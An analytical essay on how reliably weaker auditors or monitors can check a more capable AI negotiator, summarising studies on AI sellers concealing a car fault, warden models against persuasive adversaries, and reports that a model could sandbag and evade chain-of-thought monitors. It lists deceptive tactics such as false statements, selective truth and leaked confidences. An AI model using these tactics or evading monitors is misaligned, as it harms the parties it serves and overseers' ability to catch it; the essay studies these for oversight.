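# Whether weaker auditors can reliably check a more capable negotiator's communications

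## One negotiator, several parties and an auditor who reads the messages

An AI negotiator is an AI system that talks separately with several people or organisations, called its principals, and proposes terms on which they could agree. Each principal sees only its own conversation, so someone else has to check what the negotiator told the others. An auditor, which can be a person or an AI system, does this by reading the negotiator's messages and reporting misconduct. Human mediators have long carried offers between separate rooms in a similar way, but an AI negotiator may be more capable than its auditor. Where such a capability gap exists, it is unclear how reliable an auditor's finding of no misconduct is, particularly if the negotiator can use strategies that the auditor has never thought of.

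Three hypothetical firms want to build a shared waste-water plant for $12 million and must agree on who pays what. Firm A would pay at most $6 million, Firm B at most $5 million and Firm C at most $4 million. Each figure is the firm's reservation price, meaning the worst terms it would accept. The limits add up to $15 million, $3 million more than the plant costs, so there is room for a deal. If A pays $5 million, B pays $4 million and C pays $3 million, each firm pays $1 million less than its limit. If A pays $6 million, B pays $3.5 million and C pays $2.5 million, the plant still gets built, but A gains nothing from the bargain. All three firms would sign either contract. In the second case, A knows it is paying its limit but doesn't know that B and C are each paying $1.5 million less than theirs.

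In the United States, companies liable for a contaminated site bargain over this kind of split when they divide the cost of cleaning it up. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected their methods in *Developing Allocations Among Potentially Responsible Parties* (1994). In *Episode 17 Fairness in Superfund Allocation Part 2a*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig's podcast on these clean-ups, a speaker recommends that the neutral third party who proposes the division first interview each party privately to find out how far they already agree on a method.

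### Why the firms talk in private

Firm A has good reason not to say "six million" in front of B and C, who would then offer to cover the remaining six million between them and refuse to move. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the effect of this kind of disclosure using AI agents that each bargained for one principal against a scripted opponent. Scores run from 0, for a deal exactly at the principal's limit, to 1, for the best deal a faithful agent could reach. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added only a sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00. The scripted opponent is harsh, since it offers exactly the disclosed limit and never budges. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit such knowledge, but the firms would be unwise to count on that.

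A private conversation removes the risk if the negotiator keeps the secret. Mediators call such a meeting a caucus. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, compared caucuses with joint sessions at a dispute centre in New York State. Observers coded statements as people made them. In the 27 hearings with full data on the disputants, 55% of the disputants' statements in caucuses gave information, against 48% in joint sessions. In the last third of the hearings the difference was much larger (54% against 33%). New proposals were also more frequent in caucuses, at 5.6% of statements against 3.2%. The coding did not distinguish bottom lines from other information, so the claim that caucuses bring them out rests on what several mediators told the researchers, not on the counts.

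The purpose of the private meeting also seems to matter. *Caucus with Care*, an analysis of 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands, found that private meetings before the joint session improved the quality of settlements when mediators used them to build rapport. For the labour cases, it recommends that mediators build trust at that stage and not press for settlement proposals.

There is less evidence on AI systems in this role, but it points to the same attraction. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), students prepared for a dispute among three roommates by talking for eight to ten minutes with either an AI mediator or a professional human one. The AI system inferred the students' priorities with about a third less error than the human mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), an AI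 mediator that received both sides' stated priorities in a quarrel over an online purchase suggested significantly more trade-offs than novice human mediators with the same information. It is less certain that the parties got better deals as a result, because that difference was only marginally significant. Neither experiment reproduces the situation of the three firms, because the mediator never carried anything from one private conversation to another. The student's two roommates were fictional, and the purchase dispute took place in one shared chat.

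Carrying messages between the parties gives the mediator an opportunity for abuse. Cooley (1997), in *Mediation Magic*, a law review article about deception by mediators, describes the mediator as having "near-absolute control" over what each side learns and when. A party rarely knows whether the other side has confided anything, and cannot tell how far any such confidence has influenced what the mediator says next. Welton and his co-authors saw a small sign of the freedom this gives mediators. In joint sessions, mediators spoke about equally well of both sides' positions, but in private they praised the complainant's position about three times as often as the respondent's, whichever party was in the room. The result fell just short of statistical significance, and the complainants may have had better cases. But nobody sitting in only one of the rooms could have noticed the pattern.

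### Kinds of misconduct

Suppose the negotiator tries to get Firm A to pay the full $6 million, perhaps because its developer rewards it for closing deals and A is the easiest firm to push. It could do this in several ways.

- It can make a false statement. It tells A that B has refused to pay more than $3.5 million, when B has offered 4.
- It can equivocate, which means telling different parties incompatible things about the same matter. It tells A that the engineers expect the plant to last thirty years and tells C that they expect fifteen.
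- It can use selective truth, influencing a party through the choice of which true things to say and which to leave out. It reminds A that A produces the most waste water, and leaves out that A's waste water is the cheapest to treat.
- It can apply pressure or framing. It presents $6 million as a discount from an opening figure of $7.5 million and urges A to sign that evening.
- It can leak a confidence. It tells B how high A is prepared to go.

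Professional negotiators disagree about which deceptions are acceptable. Cooley ranks the deceptions that mediators practise from least to most acceptable. Among the least acceptable are inventing demands that the mediator can later "drop" to close a deal, and letting one side believe that its proposal reached the other when it did not. He places choosing which issues to discuss near the harmless end, although it closely resembles selective truth. He also reports a 1988 survey of fifteen law professors, litigators and judges about what a lawyer may do in settlement talks. Fourteen would not let a lawyer call a client disabled while knowing that he was out skiing. When the opponent wrongly believed that the lawyer's clients had gone out of business, nine would let the lawyer settle without correcting the mistake and four would not. These questions were about advocates, and a neutral would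 be expected to be more candid, but the answers suggest that people can nearly agree about outright lies and still disagree deeply about silence. An auditor therefore needs a written rule on omissions before anyone can say whether it caught a violation or raised a false alarm.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish deception, which induces false beliefs, from manipulation, which influences principals towards ends that do not serve their welfare and need not involve a false belief. Pressure and framing are often manipulation in this sense. Bergen and Kraus found a mild and presumably unintended case. Their AI mediator's messages contained affirming remarks at nearly twice the rate of the human mediators' (36.6% against 18.9%). Students who talked to the AI treated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards,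 while those who talked to humans became more flexible. With 38 students and many other differences between the two kinds of mediator, this does not show that the affirming remarks hardened anyone's position, but it does show why an auditor who looks only for false statements may miss manipulation.

Agents can leak information without any strategy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to training: developers train most language models to talk with one user at a time, and a model that serves several principals in one context has no reliable record of whose information is whose. It cites an older result in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries despite explicit instructions not to. Newer models may do better at that task, but the 17 open-weight models Liu tested, released in 2025 and 2026, still revealed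 their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. An agent can also leak information about people other than its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) counts it as a separate failure when an agent asked who else saw an incident gives names, even if it has kept every fact about its own principal private.

### What an auditor might certify

"The auditor found no misconduct" could mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

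The auditor might certify that the record contains every message the negotiator sent to A, B and C. Reading the messages hardly helps with this. A reply to a missing message would reveal a gap, but a whole side conversation could be absent without leaving a trace. Assurance has to come from the system that carries and stores the messages. Every other finding depends on the record being complete, because an auditor who has no record of the negotiator's last call to Firm A cannot vouch for what the negotiator said in it.

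The auditor might instead certify that the statements are true and consistent with one another. It can check consistency better than any firm, however capable, because it can compare all three conversations. It needs no engineering knowledge to see that thirty years and fifteen years cannot both be the engineers' estimate. But if the negotiator tells all three firms the same falsehood about the plant's lifetime, the auditor would need the engineers' report to catch it.

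The third and most ambitious certificate would state that the negotiator steered no party against its interest. Selective truth, which has its own formal theory, can get past the first two certificates. The record is complete and every sentence in it is true, yet A still pays $6 million. To call this steering, the auditor has to judge what A would have agreed to if it had known what the negotiator knew, and no message contains that information. The auditor also needs a standard for a fair result, and the firms may never have agreed on one. Without a standard, the auditor can't determine whether A would have had a legitimate complaint at $5.5 million.

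A certificate of truth does not cover a leaked limit, because the statement is true even though it damages the firm whose limit it is. Yet a crude text search will find "A can go to six million" in a message to B. Liu's benchmark relies largely on similarly simple checks, computed from the log of each negotiation without a language model's judgement. They look for the limit stated as a limit, for documents that the agent shared without permission, and for agreements worse than the principal would accept. Pooled over all the models, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of at least one of the duties tested, so a signed deal is poor evidence of good conduct. The checks do not score a limit that is paraphrased or can be inferred from the pattern of offers, and Liu acknowledges some of these gaps. The contract under which A pays $6 million would also pass the test for loyalty, since that price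 is within A's limit.

The auditor also cannot wait for users to complain. Liu cites field pilots by Anthropic in which the quality of the model affected prices, but users did not notice the difference.

### How reliable the auditor is

Two lines of research bear on auditors weaker than the system they check. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker people or models supervise stronger models. In trusted monitoring, developers have a weaker model read the output of a stronger model that they do not trust. They trust the weaker model not to scheme (pursue hidden aims of its own).

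Three numbers measure an auditor's performance, whatever its method. The hit rate is the share of real misconduct that it reports. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent conduct that it reports as misconduct. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is what Firm A will care about when it receives a report.

The first two numbers can look good while the third is poor. Suppose an auditor with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% reads 1,000 negotiations, of which 50 are manipulative.

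| | Auditor reports misconduct | Auditor reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 reports are correct, a precision of about 30%. The reason is that honest negotiations outnumber manipulative ones by nineteen to one, so even a small rate of error among them produces many false reports. In general, if *b* is the share of negotiations that are manipulative, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

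precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If half of the negotiations were manipulative, the same auditor's precision would be 89%. With 5% manipulative and the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the reports to be correct, and below 0.5% for 90% to be correct. Overall accuracy is no substitute for these figures, because an auditor that never reported anything would be right in 950 of the 1,000 cases, while this one is right in 895.

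The auditor's decision to pass a negotiation is also somewhat informative. Of the 865 negotiations it passes, 10 are manipulative, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all negotiations. That rate may be low enough for many contracts, but it falls well short of a guarantee.

The unit the auditor judges also matters, because a false alarm rate that sounds excellent for single messages can be useless for whole negotiations. Suppose the negotiator sends 20 messages to each of three firms and the auditor assesses all 60 one by one. With a false alarm rate of 1% per message and independent errors, an honest negotiation has a 45% chance of drawing at least one false report.

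This arithmetic assumes an 80% hit rate, which is the least certain of the inputs. The rate has to be measured on known cases of manipulation, so it covers only strategies that somebody has already thought of. If the 50 manipulative negotiations in the test relied on false statements and leaks, the hit rate could be close to zero against a negotiator that misleads only with selective truths. The false alarm rate probably carries over better, because an honest negotiator has no reason to change its behaviour to suit the auditor.

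## Bargaining with a stronger model, with and without a monitor

A party can do badly against a more capable negotiator even if the negotiator never lies, because bargaining is a skill. An auditor that doesn't know how large this effect is may mistake skilful bargaining for misconduct, or the reverse. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) estimates the effect in a market with no auditor, where AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for one week in December 2025.

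Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Anthropic's chat system, and their owners could not intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, but they learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after completing a survey.

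Every run offered the same goods, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20, so each gap is roughly an eighth to a fifth of a typical price. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. These figures may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, since nobody assigned the deals at random and the Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

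The employees did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as even-handed. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A group this small would reveal only a strong preference, so the result does not prove that people can't tell the difference. Still, the employees could see the results of all four runs when they answered, while Firm A would see one contract and have nothing to compare it with.

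An auditor looking for false statements would not have helped the buyer of the bicycle much. In an all-Opus run, the messages about the bicycle consist of an asking price of $75, some haggling over the tyres and the latch, and an offer to split the difference at $65. The auditor would have found a clear falsehood in a different conversation, where one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. That conversation led to one employee spending a free day with another's dog.

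### How much depends on the model

Some of the employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices these employees set. Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel published in September 2026, examined the question again. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

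The employees had also ranked ten books by interest, which let Anthropic measure how well each agent knew the person it represented. The agents put a pair of books in the right order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited knowledge of their principals, and less to how they traded. If Firm A ends up with a contract that suits it badly, an auditor may therefore be unable to tell whether the negotiator steered it there or misunderstood what A wanted, because the terms could be identical in both cases.

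Both markets used only Claude models, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty or agreed on a shared budget, in groups of up to ten. The researchers measured capability by each model's Elo score on LMArena, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. More capable agents increased the total value of the agreements and also extracted more from weaker counterparts. Play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. Gaps in capability disrupted the treaty negotiations less than the other two games, and giving an agent more room to reason did not reliably improve its results.

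A weaker party might accept a smaller share of a larger total, but Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves nobody worse off. The waste-water plant offers little room for one because, if the three firms are going to build it anyway, they have $3 million of gains to divide, and anything extra a more capable negotiator wins for B and C comes out of A's share.

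The stronger model's advantage is less dependable when models from different companies negotiate. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, although highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models. It kept 27% of the gains, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as the seller. A general rating is therefore a rough proxy for the capability gap that matters in a negotiation, and an auditor that used ratings to decide which negotiations to examine closely would sometimes choose the wrong ones.

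Liang and Xu also found that an agent's instructions could matter a great deal. Their prompts gave each agent a patience figure, which set how quickly a deal lost value with each further round of bargaining, and both sides knew the figures. Patience explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in how the gains were divided. This need not contradict Anthropic's results, because an instruction to haggle aggressively changes an agent's manner, whereas a patience figure changes what the agent believes it will lose by waiting. The three firms' record should therefore include the instructions of the negotiator's operator, since an instruction to treat A's time as of little value could cost A more than any message A receives.

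The conversation also affected each side's share. When Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so the conversation had favoured the seller. With Google's stronger models, the same restriction helped sellers. An auditor who looked only at offers and final terms would miss the conversation's effect.

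### A monitor for a used-car buyer

Nobody in these experiments warned the weaker side. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would help. One language model sells a 2016 Nissan Altima and another tries to buy it. Both know the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and a published valuation of $10,990 to $12,540. Only the seller knows that the transmission has begun to fail and may need replacing within three to six months, at a cost of about $6,000. Subtracting that cost from the valuation makes the car worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500. The seller's instructions forbid it to reveal the fault. The two models have ten turns between them, and the negotiation ends without a deal if neither has closed it by then.

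The monitor is a third model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. The largest Qwen seller had about 235 billion. After each of the seller's turns, the monitor receives the message to the buyer and the seller's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It keeps no memory of earlier turns. If it flags the message as concealing or contradicting something important, it sends the buyer a warning and a short explanation before the buyer replies. In one example, the seller mentioned in its reasoning a shudder that was "temporarily masked and not documented", but told the buyer that the car ran perfectly.

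Coffey and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition. The monitor had the largest effect when a 27-billion-parameter Qwen buyer faced the 235-billion-parameter seller. The buyer walked away in about 8% of trials without the monitor and 41% with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Walk-aways rose in every pairing tested both with and without the monitor. Deals that still went through with the monitor tended to close at lower prices.

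However, every seller in the experiment was hiding the same fault, so a buyer that walked away after any warning, even a baseless one, would have seemed to make the right choice. Trials with honest sellers and sound cars would have shown whether false alarms made buyers lose good deals, and whether buyers were responding to the content of the warnings or merely to being interrupted.

The lack of honest sellers also raises the monitor's precision. Coffey and colleagues read 60 of the alerts and judged 50 of them (83.3%) correct. If half of all these sellers' messages hid the fault, the same monitor's precision would be only about 21% in a market where 5% of messages hid it. If more than half did, which is quite possible given the sellers' instructions, precision in that market would be even lower.

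### Why stronger sellers drew fewer alerts

The researchers expected more capable sellers to deceive more often, but the monitor raised 179 alerts in 100 trials with the smallest Qwen seller and 83 with the largest. Larger models may be more honest, or small monitors may miss more of their deception.

Some of the fall may be due to the buyer, which also changed. The table shows all the pairings. Its last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the precision for each seller was the same whichever buyer it faced.

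| Seller | Buyer | Alerts in 100 trials | Precision for this seller (20 alerts checked) | Implied correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 2 billion | 179 | 65% | 116 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 2 billion | 108 | 90% | 97 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 27 billion | 103 | 90% | 93 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 235 billion | 83 | 90% | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% | 91 |

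With the same small buyer, alerts fall from 179 to 108 per 100 trials. The further fall to 83 comes with a stronger buyer, and the pairing of two large Qwen models also had the highest walk-away rate. A buyer that leaves early shortens the conversation, so the monitor has fewer messages to flag. Coffey and colleagues don't report alerts per message, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to shorter conversations.

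False alarms probably account for most of the remaining gap. The smallest seller sometimes lost track of its role or wrote incoherently, and the monitor could flag this as deceit. Seven of the 20 alerts that the researchers checked for this seller were false, compared with two of 20 for the large Qwen seller. If those proportions hold for all the alerts against the same buyer, the smallest seller drew 116 correct alerts and the large Qwen seller drew 97, which reduces the gap from 71 alerts to 19.

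Even the smaller gap is uncertain. With a sample of only 20, the monitor's true precision on the smallest seller could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, or 78 to 147 correct alerts. The large seller may have drawn as many correct alerts as the smallest one. The labels are also open to doubt because the researchers labelled the alerts themselves and did not measure how often two people would agree.

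If the gap is real, the large seller may have told fewer lies or the monitor may have missed more of them. Coffey and colleagues suggest that a large model's long, intricate reasoning may overwhelm a small monitor or make the intention to deceive harder to recognise. Fewer lies would not necessarily mean a more honest seller, because every seller had orders to conceal the fault, and a skilled one may need fewer false statements to do it. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of deception may not capture an omission that contradicts nothing in the seller's reasoning.

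The study's data cannot settle the matter, because checking a sample of alerts only gives an estimate of the number of correct alerts. That number is the number of dishonest messages multiplied by the monitor's hit rate, and the check does not reveal either factor. The 97 correct alerts on the large seller would fit 100 dishonest messages and a hit rate of 97%. They would fit 400 dishonest messages and a hit rate of 24% equally well, in which case the monitor would miss about three in four. The seller had about five turns in each trial, so 400 dishonest messages is possible.

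To measure the hit rate, someone would have to read a random sample of the messages that drew no alert and count the lies among them. Coffey and colleagues checked only alerts, and they say that their audit does not measure missed deception. For now, an alert about a capable seller looks fairly trustworthy in a setting where most sellers have something to hide, but no one knows how reliably the absence of an alert indicates honesty.

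Coffey and colleagues see a more general problem, which they call the supervision paradox. If a seller's ability to hide deception grows along with its other abilities, a small monitor will eventually reach the limit of what it can detect. A larger monitor would help, but if the monitor must always be stronger than the model it checks, nothing is left to check the strongest models. Their figures are too ambiguous to show that the small monitor had reached this limit. Showing this would require comparisons with known lies across a wider range of capability gaps.

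### What the buyers did with the warnings

Coffey and colleagues conclude that the buyer's negotiating ability may limit the monitor's usefulness more than the monitor's accuracy does. Even with a monitor to warn it, the smallest Qwen buyer walked away from the largest Qwen seller in fewer than half of the trials, and many of the monitored deals closed well above a fair price for a car with a failing transmission. When both sides used the largest Qwen model, the buyer still got a poor deal in roughly 13% of trials.

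That interpretation is plausible but not certain. The small buyer's trials produced 108 alerts, but some conversations may have drawn several and others none, so some buyers who accepted a bad price may have had no warning. The published totals do not separate buyers who were warned from those who were not.

Liang and Xu's experiment also supports this interpretation. Their prompts gave the agents the formulas for calculating profit, so the agents had the means to recognise a bad contract. Yet in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract on which it would lose money. The figure was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. A warned car buyer has a harder task, because it must estimate how much the hidden fault reduces the car's value, make a lower offer and stick to it while a more persuasive model argues for the original price.

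Walking away is also a worse remedy for Firm A than for a used-car buyer, who can find another car. Suppose the auditor warns A that the negotiator has invented B's refusal to pay more than $3.5 million. If A leaves, the plant may never be built, and A loses the chance to pay $5 million for something it values at $6 million. A would do better to reject the story about B and make a new proposal, but it can't work out what to propose from the warning alone. Alternatively, the auditor's report could go to someone with the power to halt the negotiation or reopen the contract. Coffey and colleagues did not test this, since their monitor could only warn the buyer.

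The auditor also cannot count on its presence to keep the negotiator honest. In another condition with the 27-billion buyer and the 235-billion seller, the researchers told the seller in its instructions that a third party might review its reasoning and messages during the negotiation. Deals fell from 59 to 44, and walk-aways rose from 41 to 56. Alerts rose from 103 to 109, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers ran no significance tests, but a simple calculation puts the drop in deals at about twice its standard error, which is suggestive and worth testing again with more trials.

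The monitored seller closed fewer deals but did not visibly hide the fault any less. In some conversations, it abandoned its instructions and admitted to lying when it could find no other way to reach a deal. But this seller had direct orders to hide the fault, and a negotiator without such orders might respond differently to an announced audit.

### Dependence on readable reasoning

In all of these results, the monitor could read the seller's written reasoning. Coffey and colleagues did not test a monitor that saw only the messages, so we don't know how many of the correct alerts it would still have raised. It would surely have missed some. For example, "The car runs perfectly" would be an honest claim about a sound car. The monitor could identify it as false here because the seller's reasoning mentioned the fault.

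The three firms could not assume that their auditor would get the same access to the negotiator's reasoning. That reasoning passes through the operator's systems, and the operator would have to agree to share it. It would also contain the firms' secrets, because a negotiator working out a proposal may well write down all three firms' limits, and an auditor who reads its reasoning would learn them. The auditor's warnings could also reveal these secrets. The car monitor could tell the buyer exactly what the seller was hiding, since the buyer ought to have known it. But if the auditor tells A that the negotiator's story is false because B would pay $5 million, it has revealed B's confidential information to protect A.

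Even when an auditor has full access to a model's reasoning, it helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. Coffey and colleagues relied on earlier work by OpenAI in which reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. By September 2026 this was less true. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast puts the increase in control at 16.1% to 60.9%.

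OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reproduces this definition from Astra's system card (the developer's account of its safety tests). OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability once without interfering with the signals the model gives, and once with incentives to evade the monitors. Another passage, reproduced in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes Astra's "full-context monitorability" as significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of output.

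In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that it had largely instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, which is not how people normally use it. It also found no sign that the model was concealing hidden reasoning within ordinary text, and it infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would be limited comfort to Firm A, because misreporting another firm's offer takes very little reasoning. However, nobody has tested how well Astra can be monitored in a negotiation like this one.

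OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Other alignment tests also showed improvement, so it may well be real. But to the extent that the flags relied on reading the model's reasoning, this drop is ambiguous in the same way as the drop from 179 alerts to 83. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring.

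Several OpenAI researchers had warned of the decline in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Astra's architecture has added to the concern. In a looped transformer, information passes through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to adopt and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard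 for monitorability.

Until such a standard exists, an auditor who relies on the negotiator's reasoning should measure its hit rate again whenever the operator changes the underlying model, because the new model's reasoning may be much less informative. OpenAI concludes more broadly that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Firm A's own adviser would need them from the start, because it would normally see only the messages that A receives.

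## An adviser that warns people about a persuasive model

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser that, like Firm A's, sees only the conversation with the party it serves. A language model with a hidden goal, the adversary, discusses a decision with a person. After each of the adversary's messages, a weaker model, the warden, reads the conversation and either stays silent or sends the person a private note. The warden cannot block or change the adversary's messages.

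Each of the 120 participants went through four scenarios, in conversations of 9 to 11 turns. In two of the four, chosen at random, an honest agent with no hidden goal replaced the adversary. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model with no special training. Some participants had the warden in all four scenarios and the rest never had it.

People made the decision the adversary wanted in 65.4% of its conversations without the warden and 30.4% with it. Some might have chosen badly without any persuasion, so the first figure probably overstates the adversary's influence. The 35-point difference is more trustworthy because the warden was assigned at random.

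| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with the warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker more and was not the best choice for the investor | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the person's whole home directory, for a simple website project | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that the data suggested would pay less | 38 points |
| Hiring | The candidate with the weaker profile | 19 points (not significant) |

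The study had only about 60 adversarial conversations per scenario, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 19 points in hiring. Hiring may also have been harder for the warden to assess. A fund's expected return follows from its odds and fees, and a website project plainly doesn't need every file on a computer, but choosing between two candidates takes judgement. Four scenarios are too few to establish this pattern. If it holds, it is bad news for Firm A, because deciding whether $6 million is a fair share of the plant is more like choosing a candidate than calculating a return.

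### What false alarms cost

The researchers counted an honest agent as successful when the person made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate. The warden reduced honest agents' success rate by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring scenario, it too often mistook discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation and encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst case.

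Some of the adviser's mistaken notes closely resemble its correct ones. It correctly warned one participant that the adversary was "persistently pushing" a poor fund called Harbor, but mistakenly warned another that an honest agent was "consistently emphasizing" Anchor, the fund with the best expected return. An honest negotiator that keeps explaining to A why $5 million is reasonable could draw the same warning as a manipulative one that keeps arguing for $6 million.

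The warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the study were adversarial. If only 50 negotiations in 1,000 were manipulative, as in the earlier example, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions in the manipulative negotiations and cause about 82 in the honest ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of negotiations are manipulative.

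Either mistake can lose Firm A the same amount. It loses $1 million if the negotiator talks it into paying $6 million instead of $5 million, and $1 million if a false alarm makes it abandon an honest contract at $5 million, in which case B and C lose their gains as well. People in the study did not always react so drastically. When the warden objected to a justified request for a folder, they typically offered something narrower, such as a single file. In the board pitch, the warden moved people talking to an honest agent towards the better choice. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain because there were only 240 honest conversations in total. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be anywhere between zero and twice that.

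### How capable the warden has to be

Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the people with language models so that they could vary the warden's capability. Their benchmark, COAX-Bench, has 14 scenarios, including one in which a salesman offers a charity a subscription it doesn't need and one in which an AI system asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. They ran 16,212 simulated conversations. To compare wardens, they used seven model families, including Claude and Llama. In each family, the strongest model was the adversary and the weakest was its target.

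The adversary succeeded in 34.7% of conversations with no warden. That fell to 13.5% with a weak warden (the same model as the target), 12.8% with a mid-strength one and 10.8% with a strong one (the same model as the adversary). Strong wardens did significantly better than weak ones, but weak ones already achieved 21.2 of the 23.9 percentage points of reduction. The researchers also tested small wardens against three of the most effective adversaries, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping adversaries with sparing honest agents.

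This is the strongest evidence so far that a weak auditor can help, because the warden changed what real people decided even though it saw only the messages and the agents were honest half the time. The used-car monitor could read the seller's reasoning and was never tested on an honest seller.

But the comparison between weak and strong wardens comes entirely from simulations, and simulated targets facing an adversary followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. Wachowiak and colleagues also don't report honest agents' losses separately for weak and strong wardens, and a weak warden could match a strong one at stopping adversaries by warning more often. Honest agents lost 14.8 points in the simulations, averaged over all the wardens, so the break-even share of manipulative negotiations rises from a fifth to about two fifths.

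The notes were a poor guide to whether an agent was adversarial or honest. Wardens sent "high risk" notes a little more than twice as often about adversaries as about honest agents. At that rate, if 5% of negotiators were manipulative, only about one in ten "high risk" notes would be about a manipulative one.

### Specific advice and general suspicion

Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether the warden's notes work only by making people wary, in which case a single warning at the start would be simpler. They gave some simulated targets no warden, but told them to watch for urgency, flattery, guilt and unverifiable claims. These sceptical targets resisted about as well as targets with some of the wardens, but several other wardens worked better than the instruction. In a further test, the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation carried some risk. Adversaries succeeded 23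 points more often than when the warden could explain the problem and recommend a response, so the content of the advice mattered, at least for targets simulated by a language model.

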